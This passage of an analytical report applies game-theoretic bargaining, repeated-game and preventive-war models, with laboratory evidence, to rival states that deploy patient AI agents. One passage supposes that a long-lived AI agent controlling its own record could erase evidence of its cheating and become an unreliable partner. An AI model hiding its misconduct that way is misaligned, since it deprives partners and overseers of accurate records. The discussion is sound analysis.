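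A state may sometimes gain an advantage even if its rival only suspects that it has a patient agent. Rubinstein (1985), in *A Bargaining Model with Incomplete Information About Time Preferences*, studies players who do not fully know each other's patience. *One-Sided Uncertainty and Delay in Reputational Bargaining* examines a similar case, in which one player is unsure which of two discount rates the other uses, and adds a small chance that a player will never move from its opening demand. The talks usually end almost immediately, and the uncertain player gets nearly what it would have got from an opponent known to be the more patient type. B might therefore have to concede most of the field merely because A could have a patient agent. However, the model treats a player's patience as fixed, while a government can choose how patient its agent is and soon change it, so the model probably overstates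 what A would gain from a rumour.

### When both sides hold out

Abreu and Gul's model includes Schelling's inflexible agent and does produce delay. Each player has a small chance of being obstinate, meaning that it always demands the same share and never accepts less. A flexible player can pretend to be obstinate and hope that the other gives in first. Both hold out because revealing that they are flexible amounts to surrender.

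Levin (2006), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, gives a simplified version with formulas. If *i* demands the share α*i* and *j* demands α*j*, and together they demand more than the whole, then in equilibrium *i* gives in at a constant rate:

λ*i* = r*j*(1 − α*i*) / (α*i* + α*j* − 1)

Here r*j* is the other player's discount rate. It appears in the formula because *i* must concede just often enough to make *j* willing to keep waiting. The more impatient *j* is, the higher the chance of an early concession must be.

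Suppose each state demands 60 units of the field and has a 5 per cent chance of being obstinate. The table shows three cases calculated from Levin's formulas. The last column gives the values for a flexible state as a steady number of units a year.

| Discount rates | Concession at the start | Half of stand-offs end within | Last possible concession | Value to A and to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B both 10% | none | 1.7 years | 15 years | 40 and 40 |
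| A 1%, B 10% | B, with 93% probability | no time at all | 15 years | 59 and 40 |
| A and B both 1% | none | 17 years | 150 years | 40 and 40 |

The unequal case is the quickest to settle. A flexible A would have to give in at a rate of 20 per cent a year to keep impatient B waiting, so each year that A stands firm is strong evidence that it is obstinate. B would need to give in at only 2 per cent a year to keep A waiting, so A learns very little from a year of firmness by B. A can therefore convince B that it is obstinate long before B can convince A, and B does best to yield at the start. Abreu and Gul describe a player as stronger when it demands less, when it is more likely to be obstinate, and when its opponent is more impatient.

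On these numbers, the most troublesome part of the transition is its end, when both states have patient agents and half of all stand-offs would last more than 17 years. Each state loses no more from this delay than an impatient state would from a shorter one, because patient states care so little about waiting. But the model leaves out collisions at sea, coups and false alarms. If each year of an unresolved dispute carries some risk of a clash, a 17-year stand-off carries about ten times the risk of one that lasts 1.7 years. Fearon's 1998 model also predicts longer stand-offs when states expect an agreement to last.

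There is also a small chance that both states are truly obstinate and never agree. If each has a 5 per cent chance of being obstinate, the chance that both are is 1 in 400. If each instead had a 30 per cent chance of having given its agent demands that nobody could revise, the chance that both had done so would be about 1 in 11. Locking in an agent's demands may therefore benefit one state but be dangerous when both do it.

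Abreu and Gul find that delay disappears as the chance of obstinacy approaches zero. If the players can also choose among many possible demands, their shares become inversely proportional to their discount rates. A would get about 91 units and B about 9, almost exactly Rubinstein's division. Because the two models reach this result by different reasoning, their agreement makes the patient side's advantage more credible as a prediction about rational players. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) provide some evidence about real players in *Bargaining and reputation*, which tested the model in a laboratory. Participants did imitate obstinate bargainers, as the theory predicts, though some opened by yielding to them.

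### Reputation over many dealings

When states bargain repeatedly rather than over a single treaty, a patient state can accept early losses to build a reputation for being unyielding that benefits it later. *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1989) considers one lasting player who meets a series of opponents, each of whom plays once after seeing what happened before. If opponents give any positive probability, however small, to the lasting player being a type that always takes the action it would most like to commit to publicly, then a patient enough player gets nearly as much as if it could make that commitment.

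The reasoning depends on how fast opponents learn. Suppose A negotiates fishing rights with a different small government every year. A deal on A's terms is worth 100 units to A, and a failed negotiation is worth nothing. The governments initially think there is a 1 per cent chance that A always insists on its terms. Each gives way if it thinks the chance that A will insist this year is at least 50 per cent. Whenever a government puts that chance lower and A insists, the estimated chance that A always insists at least doubles. That estimate starts at 1 per cent and cannot exceed 100 per cent, so it can double at most six times. If A insists every year, it will therefore fail to get its terms in at most six of those years.

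Those six years lower a patient state's average payoff only slightly. *Reputation* (Manea 2016) gives the general formula. The guaranteed payoff is δ^*k* times the payoff from binding oneself, plus (1 − δ^*k*) times the worst payoff from standing firm, where *k* is the largest number of years the opponents can resist. If *k* is 6, A is sure of an average of at least 94 units a year when its discount factor δ is 0.99, but only 53 when it is 0.90. Patience raises A's guaranteed payoff but doesn't change how quickly anyone learns.

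A rival such as B will still be there next year, so it may resist now to find out what kind of opponent it faces. Schmidt (1993), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Characterization in Repeated Games with Conflicting Interests*, extends the result to two lasting players, but only when the action the first player would like to commit to holds the second to the lowest payoff it can guarantee itself. Schmidt (1992), a working paper with the same title, shows that this condition is necessary and adds that the first player must be patient enough relative to the second. The more patient the second player is, the more patient the first must be. The result holds because an impatient rival will accept the losses from only a limited number of tests.

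An arms agreement that benefits both sides does not meet the first condition, while a demand that leaves B with no more than it could get by walking away comes much closer to meeting it. Reputation therefore helps a patient state more in driving its rival down to that minimum than in holding it to a bargain that benefits both. If both states can build a reputation, Schmidt finds that the advantage goes to the one that is sufficiently more patient, or to the one its rival already thought more likely to be committed.

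### What B loses when A's agents arrive

If B's government understands this before A's agents start work, it can foresee its share falling from 47 units to 8. B's army and its claim to the field would be unchanged, but it would have less bargaining power. B therefore has a reason to rush a treaty through or to hinder the agents' arrival.

B loses less if it can fight. Suppose either state could start a one-year war with even odds of winning, during which no gas would flow and each side would lose 10 units. At a discount factor of 0.90, B would value war the same as a steady 44 units a year. B would fight rather than accept 8, so A would have to offer 44, and A's patience would reduce B's share by only 3 units a year instead of 39.

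Fighting early would not recover those 3 units. B's prospects in a war would be the same after the agents arrived as before, so B could wait, take its 47 units for as long as possible, and never end up with less than the 44 that a war would bring. In this example, the fear of harder bargaining does not by itself give B a reason for preventive war. A power shift is different because it reduces what B could get by fighting later.

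That protection covers only disputes for which B would credibly fight. No government would go to war over a tariff schedule, a fishing quota or a set of radio frequencies. In hundreds of such negotiations, A's agents could push B much closer to 8 units than to 44, and B could do little except delay or find a patient agent of its own. If A spent the proceeds on ships and data centres, B's chance of winning a war would also start to fall, giving B a motive for preventive war that A's patience alone had not.

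## Whether agreements last when only one side is patient

No court can force A or B to keep a treaty they have signed, so it lasts only as long as each state prefers keeping it to breaking it. Patience gives A an advantage in the negotiation, but whether the treaty lasts depends mainly on B.

### The less patient state decides

Suppose states A and B agree to limit their military AI programmes. In each round, a state either keeps to the limit or secretly exceeds it. Each gets 3 if both keep to the limit and 1 if both exceed it. If only one exceeds it, that state gets 5 and the other gets 0. These hypothetical payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma.

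The harshest response to cheating is never to cooperate again. Under that threat, a state that keeps the agreement gets 3 in every round, while a state that cheats gets 5 once and 1 in every later round. With discount factor δ, keeping the agreement is at least as good if

3 / (1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ / (1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 0.5. The language models in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments faced the same threshold.

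Now let A have a discount factor of 0.95 and B one of 0.40. For A, the agreement is worth 60 and cheating is worth 24. For B, the agreement is worth 5 and cheating is worth about 5.7, so B will cheat. A can foresee this and has no reason to keep to the limit either, so both states get 1 a round. A cannot deter B with a stronger threat, because B can always secure 1 a round by exceeding the limit.

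A round here lasts as long as it takes to discover and answer cheating, so a state's discount factor depends on the speed of detection as well as on its patience. If the payoffs are yearly amounts, B in the gas field example, which discounts at 10 per cent a year, would keep the equal agreement as long as cheating was discovered within about seven years. Its factor would fall to 0.40 only if cheating could stay hidden for nearly ten years. A, which discounts at 1 per cent a year, would keep the agreement even if detection took more than sixty years. Better inspection therefore has the same effect on B as greater patience.

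### Paying B to keep its word

A can also preserve the agreement by paying B after each round in which both keep to the limit. B needs at least 5 − 4 × 0.40, or 3.4 a round, to prefer the agreement, so A pays 0.4 and keeps 2.6.

A has to prefer this arrangement too. With the payments, the agreement is worth 52 to A, far more than the 24 it could get by cheating. A could also wait for B to cooperate and then refuse to pay, but it would save only 0.4 and then lose 1.6 in every later round, a loss worth about 30 today.

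In this example, payments can sustain cooperation whenever the two discount factors add up to at least 1. A patient partner can make up for an impatient one, but only up to a point. If B ignored the future entirely, it would want the full 5 every round, leaving A with 1, no more than it gets without an agreement. Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin (1990) study this limiting case in general in *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players*, and find that the side that ignores the future must be playing its best immediate response in every outcome.

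A pays least if it pays as soon as inspectors confirm that B has kept to the limit. If A paid one round late, B would discount the money and want 1 instead of 0.4. If A paid before B had acted, B could take the money and cheat, so A would again have to offer 1 to make the later payments worth waiting for.

Patience gives A less of an advantage here than in bargaining. In Rubinstein's division of the gas field, A's patience brought it 92 of the 100 units, since B could only lose by refusing. Here B can gain by cheating, so A can keep at most 2.6 of the 6 units that cooperation produces each round, leaving B 3.4. A's bargaining power can still get B to accept 3.4 rather than 4, since B would keep either agreement. But if A's agent pushed B down to 3.2, B might sign and then cheat. A government that judged its agent only by the terms it secured would therefore reward treaties that were likely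 to collapse.

### Trading early gains for late ones

States with unequal patience can also gain by trading benefits over time. B cares most about the next few years, while A cares about all of them, so B can take its benefits early and A can take its own later. In *Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences*, Lehrer and Pauzner (1999) showed that such trades usually allow combinations of payoffs that players with the same discount factor could not reach. They also showed that self-interested players cannot sustain some of these trades, however patient they are.

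Both results occur in the same prisoner's dilemma if each round lasts a year and the discount factors are 0.99 for A and 0.90 for B. For each state, the table shows the constant yearly payoff that would be worth as much as each plan.

| Plan | Value to A | Value to B | Would B keep to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back every year | 3.0 | 3.0 | yes |
| Only A holds back for ten years, then only B does, for ever | 4.5 | 3.3 | no |
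| Only A holds back for ten years, then years in which both do alternate with years in which only B does | 3.6 | 3.8 | yes |

The plan in the middle row is better for both states than equal cooperation. With equal discount factors, the two values could never add up to more than 6, but here they add up to 7.8. The plan fails in the eleventh year, because B has had its gains and would get nothing more by keeping the agreement. B could get 1 a year by breaking it, and would do so at any discount factor. A would foresee this and never begin the ten years of sacrifice. In the last row, A takes less in the later years and leaves B enough to make keeping the agreement worthwhile.

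Kochov and Song (2023), in *Intertemporal Hedging and Trade in Repeated Games with Recursive Utility*, explain the limit by comparing the less patient player to a borrower. Impatient people in a market borrow until they have little left, but a borrower in a repeated game will refuse to repay once its prospects fall below what it could secure alone.

According to *Repeated Games Without Public Randomization* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2019), Lehrer and Pauzner's proof has a narrow setting. It covers two players, relies on a random signal that both can see, and holds fixed the ratio between the logarithms of their discount factors. The fixed ratio suits states that deal with each other more and more often, because shorter rounds bring both factors closer to 1 but a state that discounts ten times as fast as its rival continues to do so. Dasgupta and Ghosh do without the random signal and construct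 strategies that carry out the trades. If a player cheats during the early phase, the others punish it and then resume the plan where it stopped, so one violation need not end the agreement.

People make trades of this kind in the laboratory. Agranov, Kim and Yariv (2023), in *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences*, had 204 participants at Princeton play a repeated game in pairs. If the two players coordinated, one received 6 points and the other 1, and if they failed, both received nothing. To create differences in patience, the researchers gave each player a separate chance of remaining in the game after every round. When one player had a 90 per cent chance and the other 30 per cent, nearly all pairs gave the impatient player the 6 points for the first two or three rounds and the patient player the 6 points from then on. The most efficient plan was to switch after two rounds.

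When one player had a 40 per cent chance and the other had 30 per cent, most pairs took turns, though a substantial share still made the trade. Coordination failures were rarer than when both players had a 30 per cent chance, because players could use even this small difference to decide who should go first.

The players could chat before each game. They had little temptation to cheat, because an impatient player whose turn at the top had ended still got 1 point by going along and nothing by refusing. The experiment therefore shows that people see the opportunity for trade, but not that B would keep its side of an arms agreement.

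If B, the impatient state, cannot go back on a deal, A can gain a lot by giving up very little. *Asymmetrically Discounted Stochastic Games* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the patient player has a discount factor of 0.9 and the impatient player has one of 0.1. The impatient player accepts a loss of 1 in every later round in return for one-ninth of a unit now. Valued today, those losses amount to only one-ninth for the impatient player but are worth 9 to the patient player. The deal holds because the impatient player's first move takes it to a position from which it cannot return.

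A similar treaty would be much less secure between states. A government of B might sell a permanent concession, such as a lease on a port, for a small sum that it could spend before an election. Later governments would be bound by the concession without having received the money, so they would have a strong reason to repudiate the deal.

### When neither state knows how patient the other is

So far, we have assumed that A knows exactly how much B needs. If both states use agents with private instructions, neither may know the other's discount factor. Maor and Solan (2018) examine this problem in *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors*, using a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. If the players know each other's discount factors, each needs a factor of at least one third to cooperate. If they do not, each must also think it sufficiently likely that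 the other will cooperate.

That requirement makes cooperation depend on what each state thinks the other believes. A may be patient and sure that B is patient too, yet refuse to cooperate because it thinks B expects A to be impatient and cheat. Having each state reveal its patience in the first round does not always help, because a patient state that expects an impatient opponent would rather cheat in that round than be exploited.

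Maor and Solan find that the more patient a player is, the less confident it needs to be. In the game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the same reasoning gives a minimum probability of (1 − δ) / (3δ − 1). With a discount factor of 0.95, A would try cooperating if it saw a 3 per cent chance that B would do the same, because it would lose only 1 unit in the first round if it were wrong and would gain for a very long time if it were right. A state with a discount factor of 0.6 would need a 50 per cent chance.

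A's patience therefore makes A willing to take the first risk but does not reduce the confidence that B needs. A could reassure B by publishing its agent's instructions, which would also help A in bargaining. B has reasons both to reveal and to hide its own patience. If B seems somewhat impatient, A may offer it a payment, but if B seems too impatient, A may not cooperate at all. Small doubts need not prevent cooperation. Maor and Solan show that in the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation can survive under nearly as wide a range of conditions when the players are almost certain of each other's discount factors as when they know them.

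### A long future makes agreements easier to keep and harder to reach

Greater patience on both sides makes cheating less attractive, but it can delay the agreement. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, models negotiation and enforcement together. Two states first choose between two deals. Each prefers a different one, and neither gets the benefits of cooperation until one gives in. They then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under the chosen deal, in which a state can cheat for a certain time before the other notices.

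In the enforcement phase, a deal holds more easily if the states discount the future less, detect cheating sooner, gain less from it and lose more when cooperation collapses. Between equally powerful states, equal terms are easier to enforce than unequal ones, because the state with the worse terms has more reason to cheat.

Patience has the opposite effect on the negotiation, by delaying agreement. A better deal brings benefits for as long as the treaty lasts, so the less a state discounts the future, the more it stands to gain by holding out. It also loses less by waiting, because agreeing next year is almost as good as agreeing today. In one of Fearon's numerical examples, the better deal is worth 20 per cent more than the worse one and both states discount at 10 per cent a year. In the slowest equilibrium, they have a 63 per cent chance of agreeing within a year. If both discounted at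 1 per cent, that chance would fall to about 10 per cent under his formula, and the average wait would rise from one year to ten.

States agree sooner when the benefits of a deal will last only a short time, because there is less to win by holding out. A and B might therefore find it easier to agree on a limit for the next five years than on a permanent one.

Fearon gives both states the same discount rate, so his model does not cover the period when only A is patient. Combining it with the bargaining results suggests, by inference, that the states may sign quickly during this period because B tends to give way early, but on terms that B has reason to break. It also suggests that once both are patient, they could keep almost any treaty but might take much longer to agree on one.

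Fearon finds support for his argument in the Cold War. Both superpowers expected to deal with each other for decades, which should have made arms control easy to sustain, yet they raced for years, partly because they could not check compliance. The Soviet Union refused inspections on its territory because it expected inspectors to spy. But Fearon thinks disagreement over terms was the larger obstacle. In June 1955 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. Fearon reads this as a decision to bear the costs of the race and wait for the other side to give in.

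Serious negotiation began when the states could verify compliance. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere needed no inspectors, because each side could detect the other's tests from a distance. Satellites later let both sides monitor the missile limits in the SALT I agreements of 1972. The hardest questions in those talks were which missiles to count, how many anti-missile systems each side could have, and where those systems could be placed.

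Trade negotiations followed a similar course. The main concessions in the Kennedy Round, a set of world trade talks, came in May 1967, just before the American government's authority to negotiate ran out. In the later Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let several deadlines pass while each waited for the other to yield on farm subsidies. Fearon argues that they bargained so hard because they expected the result to bind them.

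This evidence is suggestive but does not test the effect of patience closely. Complicated subjects and domestic politics also slow negotiations. Fearon could not measure discount rates, so he used how long states expected an agreement to last as a rough substitute. States also rarely negotiate seriously over treaties they could not enforce. Cheating may therefore play a small part in the records of actual negotiations only because of this selection effect, which leaves out the hardest cases.

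Fearon's model allows only two possible deals. If states can propose any division and know each other's interests, they usually agree at once, as in Rubinstein's model. When each has private information, only some equilibria have long delays. Fearon doubts that leaders' personal impatience explains much of why some states are less patient than others, and gives more weight to unstable governments and elections. An AI agent with lasting authority over a treaty could reduce the influence of both, which would strengthen Fearon's trade-off.

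### Long lives and edited records

Retaliation works only if others find out about cheating. Pei (2024), in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, studies what happens when players can delete the evidence. Members of two large populations meet at random, one pair at a time, and each sees only the record its partner has chosen to disclose. After every meeting, a player can erase the signal its own action produced. Pei's motivating example is a restaurant that bribes customers to remove bad reviews.

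If players live long enough, they almost never cooperate, however patient they are. A player that cheats can erase the resulting signal and keep its old record, so cheating never makes its prospects worse. A player therefore cooperates only to improve its record, and once the record is as good as it can be, it has no reason to keep cooperating. A very long-lived player would spend most of its life after reaching that point.

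Players with lives of intermediate length can sustain some cooperation if a player gives up less by cooperating with a cheat than with a cooperator. The prisoner's dilemma above meets this condition, since a player who cooperates gives up 1 unit against a cheat and 2 against a cooperator. In Pei's arrangement, newcomers cooperate until they have one good signal on record, and established players exploit these newcomers. When lives are very long, there are too few newcomers to exploit, relative to the number of established players, for building a record to be worthwhile.

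Most models of repeated games treat a longer life and a higher discount factor as the same thing. Pei separates them and finds that the harm comes from the long life, which is closer to staying power than to patience. An AI agent that is never replaced could therefore be a less reliable partner than a human official if it controlled its own record. Donors in Zhu and colleagues' experiment did not control their records, because the recipients wrote the messages.

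The result does not apply directly to A and B, because two states that deal with each other every year remember what happened. It applies more naturally to large numbers of AI agents that trade with strangers. But a state can choose which accidents, test results and inspection reports to publish, and third countries deciding whether to trust it may see little else. The state would lose that choice if the other party or an independent inspector kept the record.

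## When a coming shift of power makes war rational, and what laboratory tests found

Inspection and payments can sustain an arms agreement while the two states' strength stays roughly the same. If A is about to become much stronger, B has to compare a war it could fight now with the terms it would have to accept later. Fearon's formula for this comparison includes a discount factor, so it shows how patience affects the danger of a power shift.

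### From B's choice to a formula

Fearon's model fits the gas field with small changes. In each period, A announces how much of the field's yield it will keep, and B either accepts the rest or goes to war. The winner of a war keeps the whole field forever. Both states know each other's strength and aims. A's chance of winning is p1 in the first period and a higher p2 in every later one. War costs B a one-off amount c, measured in units where the whole yield of one period is 1. Fearon gives both states the same discount factor δ, but only B's choices matter for the result.

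If B fights at once, it wins the field with probability 1 − p1. A payment of 1 in every period is worth 1/(1 − δ), so war is worth

(1 − p1)/(1 − δ) − c

If B waits, A will grow stronger and then leave B just enough to make war pointless. A one-off loss of c is equivalent to a steady loss of c(1 − δ) a period, so from the second period on B will get

1 − p2 − c(1 − δ)

A can try to make up for this in advance, but the most it can give B in the first period is the whole yield. Peace is therefore worth at most

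1 + δ[1 − p2 − c(1 − δ)]/(1 − δ)

B fights if war is worth more than that. Multiplying both values by 1 − δ and cancelling terms leaves Fearon's condition:

δ·p2 − p1 > c(1 − δ)²

The left side measures the shift in power, with A's later strength discounted. The right side is B's gain from keeping the peace, which is small because it lasts only one period. B avoids the losses of war, but from the second period on A exploits B's reluctance to fight and takes that gain for itself.

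As δ approaches 1, the right side approaches zero, and B will fight over almost any growth in A's strength. This extreme result depends on war harming B only once and the prize lasting forever. If a nuclear war would ruin both states permanently, a patient B would also count the harm in every later year.

Fearon points out that B also has a commitment problem. If B could commit to fighting later rather than accepting worse terms, A would have to keep offering good terms, and B would have no reason to fight now. An AI agent whose instructions B's government could not revise might make this commitment possible.

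### How patient B has to be

Suppose A's agents will raise its chance of winning a war from 0.4 to 0.8 in ten years, so each period lasts a decade. A war would cost B five years of the field's full output, so c is 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.6 per decade, both sides of Fearon's condition equal 0.08. B therefore fights if its discount factor is above 0.6, which means a discount rate below about 5.2 per cent a year.

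The table shows how much A would have to give B during the first decade to prevent war.

| B's discount rate per year | What B needs, as a share of the decade's yield | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48% | peace |
| 8% | 62% | peace |
| 6% | 86% | peace |
| 4% | 127% | war |
| 1% | 438% | war |

In the gas field example, B's usual discount rate is 10 per cent, so it would accept a little under half the field for ten years, even though A would take everything after that. At A's rate of 1 per cent, B would want more than four times what the field could produce in that decade.

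In *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future*, McBride and Skaperdas (2009) attribute war in Fearon's model to this limit on what one state can transfer to the other. If A could add money from elsewhere, it could prevent some of these wars. With B discounting at 4 per cent, A would need to add money worth about 2.7 years of the field's output.

A faster shift leaves A less time to buy B off. Suppose the same shift takes two years instead of ten. The cost of war is unchanged, but it now equals 2.5 two-year yields. Fearon's formula alone would put the threshold discount rate at about 17 per cent a year, but A would then have to take more than the whole field after the shift, which is impossible. If A can take at most the whole field, B fights if it discounts at less than about 10 per cent a year. At its usual rate, B would be almost indifferent between war and peace. It would accept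 a ten-year shift much more readily.

### Powell's general version

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that large, rapid shifts of power are the common mechanism behind several kinds of war. The idea does not depend on A making all the demands. Let V be the value today of holding the whole field for ever, W what B could get by fighting today, and M what A will be able to secure for itself from the next period on. A cannot credibly promise to take less than M later. If both states have the same discount factor, B can therefore get at most V − δM from peace, and it fights if

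W + δM > V

With Fearon's payoffs, this becomes his condition again.

Powell's mechanism also covers wars caused by the advantage of striking first. In Fearon's version, no peaceful division can hold if attacking first rather than second raises a state's chance of winning by more than the two states' combined costs of war, measured as a fraction of the prize. If A would win 70 per cent of the wars it started and 40 per cent of those B started, peace would fail if the combined costs were below 30 per cent of the prize. Fearon doubts that this explains many wars by itself, because states have lived in peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks a first-strike advantage more often makes other disputes harder to settle.

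The mechanism also applies when the disputed object is itself a source of power. In 1939, Finland refused to give up some small islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. Fearon reports that the Finns feared he would use the islands to demand more. A concession can lead to war in this way only if even the smallest possible one shifts the military balance abruptly. That condition suggests that agreements to transfer chips differ from agreements to transfer model weights, because states can hand over chips in small lots, while whoever receives a trained model's weights gets all its abilities at once.

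War can be rational in these models even though the states already know everything relevant, so better information would not remove the danger. Powell notes that Britain became less willing to accommodate Hitler as it learned more about his aims. AI agents that forecast military power accurately might prevent some wars caused by misjudgment, but they could also show B exactly how much it was about to lose.

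### Whose patience matters

When A makes the demands, as in Fearon's model, B's patience determines whether the shift leads to war. Lowering A's discount rate from 10 per cent to 1 per cent would not change any number in the table. *The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley 2011) quotes the political scientists Streich and Levy making a similar point, that the more weight a declining state gives to the future, the stronger its incentive to fight now.

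A's patience can help to keep the peace, which fits Chadefaux's finding about impatient rising states. At a discount rate of 6 per cent, B wants 86 per cent of the yield for ten years. A patient State A would concede this, but if A cared only about the current decade and could fight without losing much, it might prefer its 40 per cent chance of winning the whole field.

If only A has patient agents, they therefore add to this risk mainly by making the power shift larger or faster. Better planning could raise p2, and faster weapons development could shorten the time until A reaches it. An impatient agent with the same skills would pose the same threat to B.

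Patient advice to B is more dangerous, and B could get it long before it had agents as competent as A's. Suppose B's finance ministry uses a downloaded model to assess the gas dispute at a discount rate of 1 per cent. On the figures above, the model could correctly recommend war where B's own ministers, discounting at 10 per cent, would settle. The advice makes war more likely only if the ministers act on it.

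The earlier argument that the start of the transition is less dangerous than the end therefore holds only while B, the declining state, remains impatient. If B gained a patient adviser while A was still pulling ahead, the start could lose that relative safety.

In these models, the rising state does better by delaying war. Monteiro and Debs object that weak but rising states sometimes go to war, and cite Germany and Japan in the Second World War. Fearon's model therefore explains B's motive for preventive war but cannot rule out an attack by A for other reasons.

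### Slower shifts, doubtful shifts and other ways to bargain

The claim that only B's patience matters rests on the assumptions that the shift is certain and sudden and that A makes all the offers. The next table relaxes these assumptions one at a time. Its figures extend Fearon's model and do not come from published research. In the last two rows, a war would do as much damage to A as to B.

| Version of the example | B fights if it discounts at less than |
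|---|---|
| One jump after ten years | 5.2% |
| One jump after two years | 9.9% |
| Equal yearly steps over ten years | 5.9% |
| Equal yearly steps over forty years | 2.0% |
| One jump after ten years, with an even chance that it never comes | 3.2% |
| One jump after ten years, B makes the later offers, A discounts at 1% | 3.4% |
| One jump after ten years, B makes the later offers, A discounts at 10% | 1.0% |

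Dividing the ten-year shift into yearly steps hardly changes the threshold. B starts losing power immediately instead of after ten years, so A has less time to compensate B before B's position weakens. Stretching the shift over forty years changes the threshold a lot, because A then takes only a little from B each year and can repay B out of that year's yield.

Doubt about whether A will grow stronger also reduces the danger of war. Fearon's formula still works if B uses A's expected later strength, which is 0.6 when growth and no growth are equally likely. This assumes that B cares about average results and that both states learn after ten years whether the shift has happened. If a growing state could hide its strength, B would also risk misjudging it. Fearon leaves it to later research to combine private information with preventive motives.

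Changing who makes the offers weakens the claim most. If B makes them after the shift, it has to leave A at least what A could get from war. A expects more from war when it is patient, because it cares less about the one-off losses from fighting and more about what it would hold after winning. B therefore keeps less and is more willing to fight before the shift. When A's discount rate is 1 per cent, B fights if its own is below 3.4 per cent, but B has to be much more patient to fight when A's rate is 10 per cent.

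If the states took turns to make offers, the threshold would probably lie between these figures and the 5.2 per cent of the original example. Patience also generally strengthens a state's bargaining position, which would push the result towards the end that favours A. So when A does not control the negotiations, its patience can raise the risk of preventive war by reducing what B can expect to keep, though B must still care enough about that loss to fight over it.

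### When keeping the peace is expensive

Powell describes another cause of war, which does not require a coming shift of power. If two states must keep buying weapons to deter each other, one of them may prefer a single war that would end the expense. McBride and Skaperdas based an experiment on this idea.

Seventy-two students at the University of California, Los Angeles, took part, each with a new partner for every match. Each pair shared 100 points a round, minus a fee of 30 points per student representing the cost of arming. If both chose to split the points, each kept 20 a round. If either chose a coin flip instead, the computer picked a winner, who got 40 points in the first round and 100 in every later one. The loser lost 30 points in the first round and got nothing afterwards.

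A flip was worth an average of 5 points in the first round and 50 in each later round. Splitting was better for a player who expected only one round, but flipping was better if the chance of another round was above one third. McBride and Skaperdas set that chance at 0, 50 or 75 per cent. Each student made one choice, which applied to the whole match.

Students chose the flip 27 per cent of the time when the match was sure to end after one round, 63 per cent when there was a 50 per cent chance of another round and 66 per cent when that chance was 75 per cent. Because either player could force a flip, conflict occurred in about half of the one-round matches, 87 per cent of those with a 50 per cent chance of continuing and 92 per cent of those with a 75 per cent chance.

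The small difference between 63 and 66 per cent may reflect caution about gambling, or the order in which students faced the three conditions. In the session where the chance of continuing rose over time, flips increased from 22 to 51 to 73 per cent. In the session where it fell, students flipped slightly less at a 75 per cent chance of continuing than at a 50 per cent chance. Just over half the students flipped more often at both of these chances than in the one-round matches.

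The players could not negotiate, since peace always meant an equal division, and the game gave both the same expected future. But its payoffs suggest that A's patience could cause a war by this route even if B were very impatient. Suppose A had a discount factor of 0.75 and B cared only about the current round. B would accept a settlement that left it 5 points, and A could keep 35 a round after both had paid for arms. To A, that stream is worth 140 points and the flip is worth 155, so A would still choose to fight.

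The clearest exception to the claim that A's patience does not matter is an expensive arms race that a war could end permanently. A state with patient agents may then have a reason to fight. That reason disappears if the rivals can agree to stop the spending, or if the winner would still need the weapons after the war.

### A laboratory test of Fearon's condition

Tingley tested Fearon's model more directly. In each pair, a rising player offered a declining player a share of a resource worth one dollar per period. If the declining player rejected the offer, the two entered a lottery that cost each of them 20 cents, and the winner collected the whole dollar in every remaining period. The rising player's chance of winning was 30 per cent in the first period and 70 per cent afterwards.

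With these numbers, the threshold in Fearon's condition is a discount factor of 0.5. Tingley ran two treatments, one with a 30 per cent chance of continuing after each period and the other with a 70 per cent chance. In theory, the declining player should accept a suitable first offer in the shorter game and reject every first offer in the longer one. Thirty-six students took part in each treatment. They played everyone else in their session, then repeated the whole cycle.

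| First offers that the declining player rejected | 30% chance of continuing | 70% chance of continuing |
|---|---|---|
| All offers, first cycle | 55% | 54% |
| All offers, second cycle | 51% | 63% |
| Offers of at least 70 cents, second cycle | 35% | 61% |

In the first cycle, the longer future made no overall difference. In the second cycle, the evidence of a difference was suggestive across all offers and much clearer for generous ones, where the theory predicts the sharpest contrast. In the shorter game, an offer of 73 cents should have been just enough to prevent conflict. Rising players offered 56 cents on average in the first cycle and 63 in the second, which helps explain why so many games ended in conflict.

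Experience seems to have moved the students towards the theory. Tingley also ran the longer game with a game theory class, before and after a lecture on repeated games. Students who had heard the lecture were about 9 percentage points more likely to reject first offers, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. The students did not simply become more peaceful, even though the lecture had used the prisoner's dilemma, where a longer future supports cooperation.

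Tingley's experiment shows that a longer future can lead people to fight when they know their position will soon get worse. It cannot show whether the declining player's patience matters more than the rising player's, because Tingley gave both players the same chance of continuing.

### What made preventive wars rarer

In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) kept the length of the future fixed and changed other conditions in an experiment with 470 students in Nanjing, China. Each game had two stages, and in each stage a rising player offered a declining player a share of 10 tokens. If the players kept the peace in both stages, they received what they had agreed. If the declining player fought in either stage, both paid a cost, earlier offers lapsed, and the winner received all 20 tokens.

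In the baseline, war cost each player 5 tokens. The declining player had an 80 per cent chance of winning in the first stage and 30 per cent in the second. Fighting in the first stage earned the declining player 11 tokens on average. The rising player could offer at most 10 tokens in that stage and had no reason to offer anything in the second. A declining player who wanted the highest average payoff should therefore always fight in the first stage.

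The table shows how often the declining player fought in the first stage.

| Treatment | Theory predicts | Games with a first-stage war |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | war | 56.6% |
| Smaller shift: first chance of winning is 70% instead of 80% | peace | 41.0% |
| Rising player can commit to its second offer | peace | 44.3% |
| Two minutes of chat before each game | war | 28.9% |
| Same partner and roles for 20 games | war | 37.4% |
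| War costs 9 tokens | peace | 26.8% |
| War costs 1 token | war | 71.8% |

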